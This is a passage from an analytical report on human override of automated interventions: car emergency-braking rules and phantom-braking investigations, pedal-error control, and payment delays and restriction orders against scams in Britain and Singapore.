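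These tests cover only a few of the errors described earlier. The track cannot have bridges or overhead signs above it, and neither test includes a bend or an oncoming car. The surface is dry, and cars do not drive towards a low sun. NHTSA acknowledges that the two tests are not comprehensive, but chose them because it believes they represent the most common situations and known engineering problems.

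### The carmakers' objections

When NHTSA proposed the standard in 2023, Honda, Nissan and others objected that it ignored the choice between braking and steering. They argued that to avoid all contact at high speed, a car must brake while the driver could still swerve. Honda added that current systems would have to act when they recognized the obstacle significantly less reliably. Bosch, which makes AEB systems, found in its tests that at about 75 km/h a system could not consistently combine its sensor data in time to avoid the obstacle.

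After NHTSA adopted the standard, carmakers petitioned it to reconsider. Toyota argued that engineers can design a system to account for bends and parked cars, but not to predict what the driver in front intends to do. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, simulated one version of the test with a hidden pedestrian and found that the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds. It was concerned that a human driver following the car, who could not react that fast, might run into it.

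NHTSA replied that the carmakers had offered no data showing that false positives would become more common. It also admitted that it had too little data to say how often they occur, and its cost estimates assumed that the rate would stay the same. NHTSA considered that assumption acceptable because the expected benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so any additional rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. If a car model braked without cause, NHTSA could treat the problem as a safety defect, as it already does.

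The braking calculation supports the carmakers' claim that the system must act earlier to avoid contact at higher speeds. It doesn't show how many more false positives would result, because that depends on how much the sensors and software improve. NHTSA's assumption that the false-positive rate won't change is convenient, but the carmakers could more easily have supplied the missing figures, since they have the systems and the customer complaints.

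Volkswagen and Toyota asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to about 10 km/h, but this remedy would have done little to reduce false positives. From 80 km/h, a car allowed to hit an obstacle at 10 km/h can start braking only 0.43 metres, or 0.02 seconds, later than one that must stop completely, so it would have hardly any better evidence for deciding whether to brake. NHTSA calculated that for pedestrians alone, allowing such contact would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries and one more death a year.

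MEMA, a trade group for parts suppliers, proposed a larger change. Cars would have to avoid contact at up to about 25 mph, and above that they would only have to slow down by a realistic amount. This would address Honda's objection by letting a car wait to brake until the driver could no longer swerve. But a car that waited this long at 80 km/h (50 mph) would hit a stationary obstacle at about 47 km/h (29 mph). MEMA's proposal would have relaxed the standard at speeds above 25 mph, where NHTSA says the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur.

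The two sides also disagreed about whether cars could pass the tests. In NHTSA's 2023 research, one car avoided contact in all but three tests. In those three, the vehicle ahead braked and the car hit it at about 5 km/h or less. The Alliance objected that one car's partial success was weak evidence about the whole market. NHTSA pointed to rapid improvement in IIHS tests at 70 km/h, where the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year. In November 2024, NHTSA made a few technical changes but kept the no-contact requirement.

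### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard in January 2025. The following month, the new Trump administration asked the court to pause the case while the administration did its own review of the standard (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The Alliance did not oppose the request, and the court granted it. The case was still on hold in April 2026, and the original deadline of September 1, 2029, remained in force.

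On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. In the press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison explains that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024, NHTSA had cited the pace of improvement as evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029.

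The proposal would not relax the no-contact requirement, but NHTSA is also asking for public comments and data on whether the standard is practicable, on false positives and on the dangers of unexpected braking. This gives carmakers another chance to supply the figures that were missing in 2024. The deadline will not change unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

Safety groups oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary, noting that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare. The group finds the decision especially puzzling because the government is speeding up approval of self-driving vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. It also says that about 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB).

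The comparison with self-driving vehicles is weaker than it looks, because their software knows the planned path and doesn't have to guess whether a driver is about to swerve. The 90% figure is also weak evidence that cars can pass the new tests, because the systems it counts may meet only a much lower standard.

### What cars already have

Manufacturers installed most of the AEB systems on American roads under a voluntary commitment they negotiated with IIHS and NHTSA in 2016. They promised to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and of up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. According to IIHS, Stellantis was the last company to meet the final target.

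The commitment requires far less than FMVSS 127. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. So a car can qualify even if it approaches the target at 25 mph and hits it at 15 mph. The system doesn't have to detect pedestrians. Many current models do much better, partly because IIHS has made the tests for its safety ratings harder.

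The European Union made AEB compulsory earlier, for newly approved models in 2022 and for all new cars in 2024. Streetsblog USA's *feds propose automatic braking rule but its not strong enough advocates warn* (2023) describes the requirement as part of a package that also includes lane-keeping systems, detection of drowsy or distracted drivers, and speed warnings. In its comments on the American proposal, MEMA noted that the European tests, unlike the American ones, allow some contact at low speed.

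## What the driver can do when the car brakes

A driver can interrupt automatic emergency braking (AEB) while it is happening, usually by pressing the accelerator hard or steering, or switch the system off beforehand if the car has a switch. The United Nations rules behind Europe's AEB requirement guarantee that the driver can interrupt the braking, and they also permit an off switch. The American standard, FMVSS 127, largely prohibits off switches and does not guarantee that the driver can interrupt the braking.

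### Interrupting the brakes

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires carmakers to give the driver a way to interrupt both the collision warning and the braking. Any "positive action" can count if it indicates that the driver is aware of the emergency. The regulation's examples are pushing the accelerator to the floor (a kick-down) and operating the indicator, and its introduction also mentions steering. Each manufacturer decides which actions its cars respond to and gives the list to the organization that tests the car for approval, so using the indicator may release the brakes in one model but not in another.

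Seiniger (2021) explains in a presentation on the UN rules that drivers can override the braking because the crash calculation may be wrong. For example, the software can't reliably detect when a driver closing in on a lorry is about to overtake. The driver can supply that information by pressing the accelerator or indicating, although a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake in a panic sends the same signal.

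FMVSS 127 leaves the rules for interrupting automatic braking to manufacturers, and its track tests don't examine interruption. The procedure published by eCFR requires the tester to release the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on, so the tests don't show how a car responds to a driver who keeps pressing the pedal.

### Switching the system off beforehand

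The two sets of rules differ most over the off switch:

| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Manufacturers may fit one if it takes at least two deliberate actions and doesn't work above 10 km/h | Manufacturers may fit one only in vehicles that a law enforcement agency owns |
| Other ways the system may go off | Automatically, for example off road, under tow or in a car wash | When the driver selects tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or when another system that interferes with AEB is active |
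| At the next start | The system comes back on after a manual switch-off | The system comes back on, unless the driver left the car in low-range four-wheel drive |

The UN switch works only below a set speed, so a driver whose car brakes for nothing on a motorway has to slow almost to a stop before switching the system off. Since 2020, regulators have clarified when the system must come back on after a new engine start, according to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A more recent proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would extend the requirement for at least two deliberate actions to cars in which turning off stability control also disables AEB, so that a driver could not lose emergency braking by pressing one button meant for something else.

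FMVSS 127 will prohibit manufacturers from fitting any control, such as an off switch, that puts AEB into a mode in which it would fail the standard's tests. The rule applies only to vehicles built from September 2029, or later if NHTSA adopts the proposed delay, so it doesn't ban off switches in today's American cars. Workshops will not be allowed to add such a control to the vehicles it covers either, because federal law prohibits them from disabling required safety equipment. The exemption in *Automatic emergency braking*, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, covers only vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies.

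Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to allow a switch for turning off automatic braking. They listed situations in which the braking could be inappropriate or dangerous, such as driving on a racetrack, following a cycling race in a support car, or moving slowly through a parade with people close by. They also worried that if a kayak on the roof jutted out over the windscreen, the sensors might detect it as an obstacle without registering a fault.

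NHTSA refused to allow a button whose only purpose is to disable AEB. It accepted that AEB may have to be off in some circumstances, but considered it safer to tie this to another function, such as tow mode. It expects a well-designed system to recognize the kayak and deactivate itself. On racetracks, it said that the standard covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, and that occasionally racing such a car doesn't justify a switch.

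This reasoning works best when the car can detect the problem. Toyota had warned that a misaligned sensor could cause false braking if AEB had to stay on, and NHTSA confirmed that a car may reduce or shut down AEB when it detects a malfunction, as long as it alerts the driver. But a car that brakes under the same bridge every morning may have no malfunction to detect, because its sensors can be clean and aligned while the software misinterprets what they measure. Under FMVSS 127, the owner of that car could only try to interrupt the braking each time.

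### One false activation, moment by moment

Baum and Laux object that emergency braking happens too fast for people to supervise in real time, so they can only control it in advance. Seiniger's figures partly support this. Systems typically start braking one to two seconds before the predicted crash, which is about as long as a surprised driver needs to respond.

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a clear motorway when its software mistakes a bridge for a stopped lorry. The braking builds up at 3 g per second to a peak of 0.9 g, the figures the Alliance used in its simulation of the hidden-pedestrian test. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice the braking, see that the road is clear and press the accelerator. The brakes take another 0.2 seconds to release, and the car then holds its speed. The driver behind also takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard.

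| Time since braking began | What happens | Speed of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The brakes begin to act | 100 km/h |
| 0.3 s | Braking reaches full force | 95 km/h |
| 1.0 s | The driver has felt the braking and is looking for an obstacle | 73 km/h |
| 1.5 s | The driver presses the accelerator, and the driver behind starts to brake | 57 km/h |
| 1.7 s | The brakes release | 51 km/h |
| 3.2 s | The car behind has slowed to the same speed, if it has not hit the first car | 51 km/h |

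By the time the override takes effect, the car has lost about half its speed. The gap to the car behind shrinks by about 21 metres, which is the speed lost (13.7 m/s) multiplied by the second driver's delay (1.5 s). A car following 15 metres behind, roughly half a second at the speed before braking, would hit the first car while going about 36 km/h faster than it.

If neither the driver nor the software cancelled the braking, the first car would stop completely, and the car behind would need a gap of about 42 metres to avoid hitting it. The override therefore prevents a crash when the following car is between 21 and 42 metres (0.75 to 1.5 seconds) behind, which is fairly common in motorway traffic. A closer car would crash even with the override.

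The override achieves much less at lower speeds. From 50 km/h, the same braking stops the car in about 1.7 seconds, just as the override would have released the brakes. A short false activation also ends before the driver can override it. If the software detects the error after one second, the car has already lost 27 km/h and the driver has not yet touched the accelerator. In this case, gentler braking helps more than a quick driver does. At 5 m/s², the minimum that the UN rules allow a system to demand in an emergency, the car would lose 29 km/h in 1.7 seconds instead of 49 km/h.

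A warning before the braking could give the driver more time to react. The UN rules require one at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking for another car, if the system can predict the collision that early and the closing speed is too high for it to avoid the crash completely. For a pedestrian, they allow the warning to come as late as the braking, and FMVSS 127 also requires only that the warning not come after the braking. If the driver in the example used the full 0.8 seconds, the brakes would release after the car had lost 24 km/h. This estimate is optimistic, because a collision warning is meant to make drivers avoid a crash, and few will press the accelerator before they have checked the road.

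### How much of the objection holds

Baum and Laux are right about a driver who has no reason to expect the braking. That driver can't prevent it from starting, and in town may be unable to change the outcome.

They are less convincing about the driver who is overtaking. This driver already knows why the car is closing in on the lorry, so doesn't need to work out whether the danger is real. The 0.7-second response time cited earlier for a driver at 120 km/h would fit within a 0.8-second warning. A driver who has already indicated may not have to react at all, if the manufacturer's list includes the indicator. In both cases the driver can stop the decision before it takes effect, as real-time supervision requires.

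The answer also depends on what counts as one decision, a difficulty Baum and Laux acknowledge when they classify automated driving. If the decision is to start braking, most drivers are too late to change it. But the software keeps checking whether the danger persists, and the UN rules allow it to abort the braking if the danger has gone. Each moment of continued braking could therefore count as a new decision, and on a motorway the driver is in time to override many of the later ones. Drivers can override AEB in the limited sense that they can cut short a long false activation at high speed, but they can't recover the speed already lost or protect a car following too closely.

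Most drivers have little control over the settings chosen beforehand, which is where Baum and Laux say the real control lies. The UN off switch offers only full protection or none, and the choice lasts only until the next start. FMVSS 127 allows adjustable warnings, but the car must pass the tests at every warning setting and after any adjustment to the braking, so drivers can make small changes at most. The manufacturer's engineers have much more advance control. They can change how the software recognizes an obstacle and when it acts in every car of a model, even after the cars have been sold. But they have to rely on the people in the car to tell them when it brakes for no reason.

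### Phantom braking in three investigations

Drivers and regulators call it phantom braking when a car brakes automatically with no obstacle in its path. In the United States, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation collects complaints about it and can open a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to a fuller engineering analysis.

NHTSA followed this course with two Honda models, the Insight and the Passport. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (NHTSA, 2025) opened the engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 295,125 vehicles. NHTSA had received 106 complaints and Honda knew of 412 reports. Removing duplicates left 475, or about one for every 620 vehicles. Three reports alleged that the braking had caused a crash. The document's table lists eight people injured in three incidents, but its text mentions only two reports of injury.

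Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limits. This is plausible for some reports, since a driver who never saw the hazard can't tell a false activation from a justified one. But many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal. Failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the fault may appear only at a particular bridge or in a certain light. Owners who are told the braking is normal are left in much the same position as the bank customers whose call-centre agents could not lift a freeze.

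The Honda Accord and CR-V case is about ten times larger. NHTSA's investigation began with about 1.7 million vehicles in February 2022, according to *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* from CBT News, an outlet for car dealers. When the agency moved to an engineering analysis in April 2024, it added the 2020 to 2022 model years, bringing the total to about 3 million. By then there were 2,876 complaints and 93 incidents involving injuries.

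NHTSA also investigated nearly 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. According to the OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, NHTSA closed the case in July 2026 after complaints dropped sharply following software updates. It considered the safety risk low, and there were no reported crashes or injuries. The complaints concerned Autopilot and related systems. Autopilot controls the car's speed continuously, so the case is not purely about emergency braking and is only roughly comparable to Honda's.

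| | Honda Insight and Passport | Honda Accord and CR-V | Tesla Model 3 and Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 295,125 | About 3 million | Nearly 695,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 vehicles | 16 | 10 | Fell sharply after updates |
| Reported crashes | 3 | 47 | None |
| Status in December 2026 | No sign of a closure or recall | No sign of a closure or recall | Closed in July 2026 |

These numbers don't measure how often the cars brake for no reason. Many drivers never report an incident, especially if nobody hits them, while news of an investigation may prompt others to complain. The crash counts are allegations that NHTSA had not yet assessed when it opened the analyses. They do show that a driver can't always reverse the effects of an emergency stop, because pressing the accelerator doesn't undo a collision from behind.

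### The slower override

Complaints can eventually lead to changes in the braking system's settings. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, the manufacturer has to recall the cars and repair them. A manufacturer can also change the software before then, as Tesla did. Either remedy can protect drivers who have never experienced a false activation, whereas pressing the accelerator only helps a driver who is already experiencing one.

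The process is slow. NHTSA took ten months to move from a preliminary evaluation of the Insight and Passport to an engineering analysis, and more than two years to do so for the Accord and CR-V. A bank that took this long to lift a block on a card would lose the customer. The engineering analysis ends without a remedy if NHTSA concludes that there is no defect. Meanwhile, owners keep driving cars that may brake without cause.

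Tesla's updates show that software can shorten the last step, since owners don't have to visit a dealer to get changes sent over the internet. A fall in complaints, however, is evidence only that phantom braking has decreased. A manufacturer can reduce phantom braking by making the software better at recognizing obstacles, or simply by raising the action threshold so that the car brakes less often. Drivers would welcome either change, but the second would also make the car miss more real hazards.

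Regulators outside the United States are considering changes to the rules as well as to particular models. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records that France raised the problem of false braking with the UN working party on automated vehicles in September 2025. French officials cited a fatal crash in Paris, media reports, and hundreds of reports to their market surveillance authority. OICA, the international carmakers' association, replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator, and that the car in the Paris crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city.

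OICA's first point is correct, but the timeline shows that it offers little to a driver who is taken by surprise. France then held a workshop in January 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026) lists a discussion at the following session on how to make the systems more reliable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS* (2026), the working party later approved a proposal by Germany and Japan for an informal group to revise Regulation 152.

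### Drivers who switch it off

A driver who loses patience with the system can turn it off without waiting for a regulator to act. The introduction to the United Nations regulation says that real road conditions should not cause so many false warnings or so much false braking that drivers are encouraged to switch the system off. Correct braking can annoy a driver as much as false braking if the driver does not understand it, and the regulation also requires manufacturers to design their systems to avoid braking when the driver would not recognize an impending collision.

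The best figures on how often drivers switch off AEB come from Volkswagen, which submitted them to NHTSA in support of an off switch. They cover more than 30,000 cars in Europe that complied with the UN rules and made over 12 million trips. About 60 of the cars, or 0.2%, had AEB switched off more than ten times. Drivers switched it off on fewer than 0.005% of trips, or about 600. Allowing for rounding, those 60 or so cars must account for most of the deactivations, and drivers of nearly all the other cars never switched it off.

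NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits in the United States differ from those in Europe and the carmakers had no evidence that American drivers would behave the same way. That is a fair criticism of the data, but the difference would have to be very large to matter. NHTSA expects the standard to save 362 lives a year. If drivers switched the system off on 0.005% of trips, and those trips were no more dangerous than others, it would save about one fewer life every 55 years. To lose 1% of the benefit, Americans would have to switch the system off 200 times as often as the drivers in Volkswagen's sample.

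The automatic reset probably helps keep the European figure low, since a driver who wants AEB off has to repeat the procedure on every trip. It also limits the damage when a driver angrily switches AEB off after a false alarm, because the system comes back on at the next start. An American rule could have included the same reset without banning the switch.

Volkswagen's figures don't show why drivers switched the system off. Some may have done so after phantom braking, and others before driving off road or onto a racetrack. To find out, manufacturers would have to match each deactivation with what the car had done shortly before, which they could do if their cars record both. The sample also provides little evidence about cars with a serious phantom-braking problem. Drivers have little reason to look for the switch if their car has never braked unnecessarily, but may use it on every trip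 if the car does so every week.

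## When the person's override is the mistake

An override improves on a machine's decision only if the person has information the machine lacks. They usually do, as when a cardholder recognizes a purchase or a driver is about to overtake. But a driver can also press the wrong pedal, and a customer who believes a fraudster can insist that the bank make the payment. If the system accepts the override in these cases, a correct intervention becomes a false negative.

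### What a "yes" is worth

A customer's confirmation is weaker evidence that a payment is genuine if customers often confirm fraudulent payments too. In the earlier example, 12% of flagged payments were fraudulent. Suppose customers confirm 98% of their own purchases and, because they misread the alert, perhaps 2% of a thief's. A "yes" then lowers the probability of fraud from 12% to 0.3%, and the bank should lift the block.

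In an authorised scam, the customer makes the payment because someone has lied about who will receive it or what it is for. A customer who believes the lie will answer "yes" almost as often as one who isn't being scammed, say 95% of the time. The same "yes" then lowers the probability of fraud only from 12% to 11.7%.

Text alerts therefore work well against theft but poorly against deception. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, up from 78.8% a year earlier. These figures cover all kinds of scams and don't give a separate share for card payments.

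Criminals also imitate banks' warnings. Many government impersonation scams begin with a call from someone posing as a bank employee, who asks about a suspicious card transaction. Singapore's major retail banks now show a notification in their apps when they call customers, so customers can check that the call is real.

### The wrong pedal

Suppose a driver has stopped 1.5 metres behind another car and presses the accelerator instead of the brake. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s², it hits the one ahead a second later at about 11 km/h. A surprised driver takes longer than that to react, and one who thinks their foot is on the brake may press even harder.

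UN Regulation 175 covers acceleration control for pedal error, a type of system designed for this mistake. According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, these systems detect objects in front of and behind the car and prevent sudden unwanted acceleration. EVKX's technical guide *Pedal Misapplication Prevention* says such a system may warn the driver, cut the power, apply the brakes or hold the car still. It responds to abnormal acceleration from low speed, whereas AEB is generally meant for collisions during ordinary driving.

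A separate international standard, BSI's *Test method to evaluate the performance of acceleration control pedal error*, describes a way to test these systems. A stationary car accelerates in a straight line, forwards or in reverse, towards another car, and testers assess whether the system avoids the collision or makes it less severe.

Regulation 175 took effect on June 23, 2025, and the United Nations (2024) treaty record lists 59 parties. Parties accept approvals granted under the regulation but don't have to require the system on every new car. Japan will require pedal-error devices on new automatic models from September 2028, according to VOI, an Indonesian news site citing Kyodo News. Most vehicles made in Japan in recent years already have one. No vehicle had been certified under Regulation 175 by May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026).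 The group drafting a related global regulation was still waiting for research on how near an obstacle should be, how fast drivers press the pedal in error, and whether the system should respond to walls.

UN News reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal. That is a concern in an ageing population, but the ratio can't show how many crashes pedal errors cause or how many the devices would prevent.

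The case for ignoring the driver is strong when the car is stationary and close to an obstacle. Hardly anyone wants full power there, and a driver who does usually loses only a moment. Exceptions include a driver trapped on a railway crossing who has to break through the barrier. On a motorway, a driver who wants full power may well be overtaking. Regulation 175 doesn't solve the problem of a driver who presses the accelerator in panic at 80 km/h and cancels justified emergency braking.

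### Four ways to make a payment harder

A car has no time to ask for a second opinion, so it can only refuse the driver's command for a moment. A bank has more choices:

| Remedy | What the customer can still do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pay immediately | The fraudster has told the customer to expect it |
| Cooling-off period | Pay after waiting | The fraudster stays in touch during the wait |
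| Second person's approval | Pay if the other person agrees | The fraudster has deceived both people |
| Refusal | Try another bank | The other bank makes the payment |

Asking the customer more questions may not help either. *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026), a speech by a Singaporean minister, mentions scammers who coached victims on what to tell bank staff.

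Some delays barely inconvenience honest customers. Singapore's major retail banks impose a cooling-off period when someone raises a transaction limit or changes their contact details, because these changes are seldom urgent. Since October 2025 they have also introduced rules to block or hold payments that would take large sums out of an account with a significant balance.

### The case for slowing payments

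In *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) argue that banks should deliberately slow down risky payments. They think the main weakness is now the lack of time to respond, rather than the accuracy of fraud models. Traditional wire frauds took two or three days of emails, but attacks using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) often take less than 90 minutes.

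The article's leading example is an employee in Hong Kong who sent money to fraudsters after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. The loss is $3.2 million in the article but $25 million in the CNN headline it cites. An alert asking the employee to confirm the payment probably wouldn't have stopped it.

Jagtiani and colleagues propose that staff phone whoever requested a suspicious payment, using a number already on file, and record the result before releasing the money. They estimate this adds about three minutes. A legitimate high-value payment that used to clear in a few minutes might take 15 to 20. They also suggest that a bank never automate certain actions, such as overriding a fraud block without a documented reason and approval.

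In the earlier cost comparison, holding the payment reduces *d*, the share of the harm that happens before someone answers. The phone call reduces *m*, the chance that the reviewer misses the fraud, because it adds information the fraudster doesn't control. A delay without new information may only postpone the same mistake. The call works well when a criminal impersonates a real executive, who can deny making the request. It is much less useful in a romance scam, where the only person to call is the fraudster.

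The evidence for the proposal is thin. Jagtiani and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical bank and point to Britain, where losses from authorised scams fell by 2% in 2024 and the number of cases fell by 20%, so the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth. The figures are also little help in judging Britain's new power to delay payments, which banks could use only in the last two months of that year.

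### Britain's extra 72 hours

British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious transfer until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, so a payment ordered on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes the change as an extra 72 hours in which to "break the spell" of the fraudster.

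The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the limits on this power:

- The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious.
- It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police, to decide whether to make the payment. It must pay as soon as it has established that it should.
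- It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason, unless that would be unlawful or the bank comes to suspect the payer too.
- It must cover interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late-payment fee, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment.

The power covers sterling transfers within the UK. It excludes card payments initiated by the payee, so it doesn't affect ordinary shop purchases that get blocked.

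Firms responding to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation warned that if a bank refuses a payment, a customer who trusts the fraudster may make it through another bank. The regulator confirmed that the first bank may try to dissuade the customer from doing so. The delay gives the bank no new right to refuse, so if the customer still insists on the fourth day, the bank has to decide under the same rules as before.

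The regulator expects firms to record how long each delay lasted and whether they eventually made the payment. Those records will be hard to interpret on their own, because a completed payment may be genuine or may have gone to a scammer after the bank failed to dissuade the customer.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore lets the police go further. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), a minister's speech introducing the law, described a 64-year-old woman who sent money for about two years to a man she had met online. He claimed to work on an oil rig and promised to marry her. Her family and the police told her it was a scam, but the police had no power to stop her at the time, and she kept paying and lost about S$400,000.

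Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 1, 2025, an officer can issue a restriction order if the officer reasonably believes that someone will send money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect them (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025). The order is meant as a last resort, after attempts at persuasion have failed.

The order stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit at Singapore's seven major retail banks, and at other banks if necessary. The person can ask the police for money for living expenses and bills. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, to a maximum of 180 days. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

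The police have rarely used the power. Sun expected five to ten orders a month, or 60 to 120 in the first year, but the police had issued 18 by June 30, 2026. Either few victims hold out against persuasion for that long, or the police apply a stricter standard than the minister expected.

Outcomes have been published so far only for the first 12 orders. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports that by February 15, 2026, the police had lifted one because they no longer considered the person at risk, two had reached the 180-day limit, and nine were still in force. Three completed cases are too few for a success rate, and the ministry's answer doesn't mention whether the people whose orders ran out went on to pay.

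The orders also block ordinary spending. Ten of the 12 people asked the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved the requests. When a member of parliament asked about milder restrictions, such as transaction limits or exempting regular bill payments, the ministry replied that these would require significant changes to the banks' systems and were not a priority. An order also covers joint accounts, so a spouse who never believed the scammer may have to ask the police for money too.

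Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million, but the orders can explain very little of this. Even if all 18 had affected that half-year, each would have had to prevent about S$5 million in losses to account for the fall. The police and banks reached far more people by text, sending over 11,700 messages to more than 9,180 victims in the same period. The police credit these messages with averting S$99.5 million in losses. That figure is an estimate of what the victims would otherwise have paid, not the result of a trial, but it suggests that a warning can still persuade many people.

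### Protecting people from their own decisions

Two opposition members supported the Singapore law but objected to its reach. Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, stressed people's right to use their own property and proposed letting them opt out. Anyone opting out would have to apply in person, wait 30 days and attend counselling, which would make it harder for a scammer to rush them.

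In *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, Lim (2025) questioned whether the police would know better than the customer. Scams can fool experts, and a request to pay a partner's hospital bill may be a lie, a real plea for help or something in between. If the victim remains determined to pay, a freeze may only postpone the loss. Lim suggested that customers could choose a trusted friend or relative, rather than the police, to freeze their transactions, or could opt out in advance.

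Sun replied that the orders are temporary and that responsibility returns to the individual when the orders expire. She also argued that the victim isn't the only one who suffers, because relatives and sometimes the government have to support people who have lost their savings. This is a good reason to offer help, but if it justified a freeze, it would also justify stopping people from risking their savings in legal ways that could burden their families, such as starting a business.

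A better argument for intervening is that the victim's choice rests on a factual mistake. The woman in Sun's example wanted to help her future husband, but he did not exist. Stopping the transfer went against her instruction but not her aim. Someone who knowingly buys a risky investment, by contrast, is getting what they chose, even if a bank employee thinks it foolish.

This argument justifies overruling people only about facts that someone else can check, such as whether the receiving account has links to earlier scams. It gives the police no special authority to judge whether a real relationship deserves the money. It also fails if the police are wrong, because they have then cut an adult off from their own money for acting on a true belief.

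Some measures avoid much of this conflict by letting people choose their own restrictions in advance. Singapore's Money Lock, for example, lets customers set aside savings that nobody, including the customer, can transfer digitally. By June 30, 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion, or roughly S$83,000 each.

Another approach is to restrict the suspected scammer's account instead of the victim's. Under amendments that parliament passed in September 2026, the police can order companies to disable suspected scam accounts for up to 30 days, with one possible extension. Goh told parliament that the threshold is lower than under existing criminal procedure so that the police can act before a scam takes place. The victim's account is left alone, but innocent people may have theirs disabled by mistake. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026)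 reports that members raised this concern in the debate.

### When a harder override is worth it

The earlier cost comparison can be extended to a customer who has already said yes. Let *q* be the probability that the payment is still a scam after the customer confirms it, and *s* the share of those scams that an extra step would stop for good. With *L* as the loss, *C* as the cost to an honest customer and *r* as the cost of staff time, the step is worthwhile if

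*qsL* > (1 − *q*)*C* + *r*

Suppose a £2,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being a scam. Delaying it costs the bank £15 in staff time and, if the transfer is genuine, costs the customer £20, so the expected cost is £33. The delay is worthwhile if it stops at least 16.5% of such scams. If a third of victims change their minds, it prevents an expected loss of about £67. If most victims pay through another bank and the delay stops only 5% of scams, it prevents an expected loss of £10, which is less than the delay costs.

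When a cardholder has confirmed a card purchase by text, the chance that it is fraudulent, *q*, is only about 0.3%. Even an extra step that stopped every remaining fraud would save an average of about £6 on a £2,000 purchase and cost about £35. Banks should therefore keep it easy to unblock ordinary card purchases, whatever they decide about transfers to strangers.

The most uncertain number is *s*. A bank could estimate it by randomly assigning borderline transfers to a warning or a delay, then counting the scams reported over the following months. The count would have to include scam payments the same customers made through other banks, or a delay that only moved the fraud to another bank would look like a success. The bank would also need to ask honest customers how much the wait had cost them. More severe measures need better evidence, because *C* may be £20 for a day's delay but thousands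 of pounds for a six-month freeze.

For cars, the corresponding evidence would come from recordings of pedal use. Manufacturers would need to know how often a sudden hard press of the accelerator near an obstacle was a mistake rather than deliberate, and what happened when the car ignored the press. Before extending pedal-error control to higher speeds, they would have to show that it can tell a panicking driver from one accelerating to get out of danger.

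## How anyone finds out whether the machine was right

Whether the machine was right is usually clearest when it does nothing. If a bank lets a thief's payment through, the cardholder will probably dispute it, and a car that fails to brake hits something. When the machine acts, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If a bank declines a payment, nobody can find out whether the cardholder would have disputed it, and if a car stops a metre short of a pedestrian, there is no crash to investigate.

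The outcomes of card fraud blocking and emergency braking are only partly clear. Banks can check whether the machine was right more easily, because they can ask the cardholder.

### Three sources of answers about a payment

| Source | When the answer arrives | Payments it covers | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
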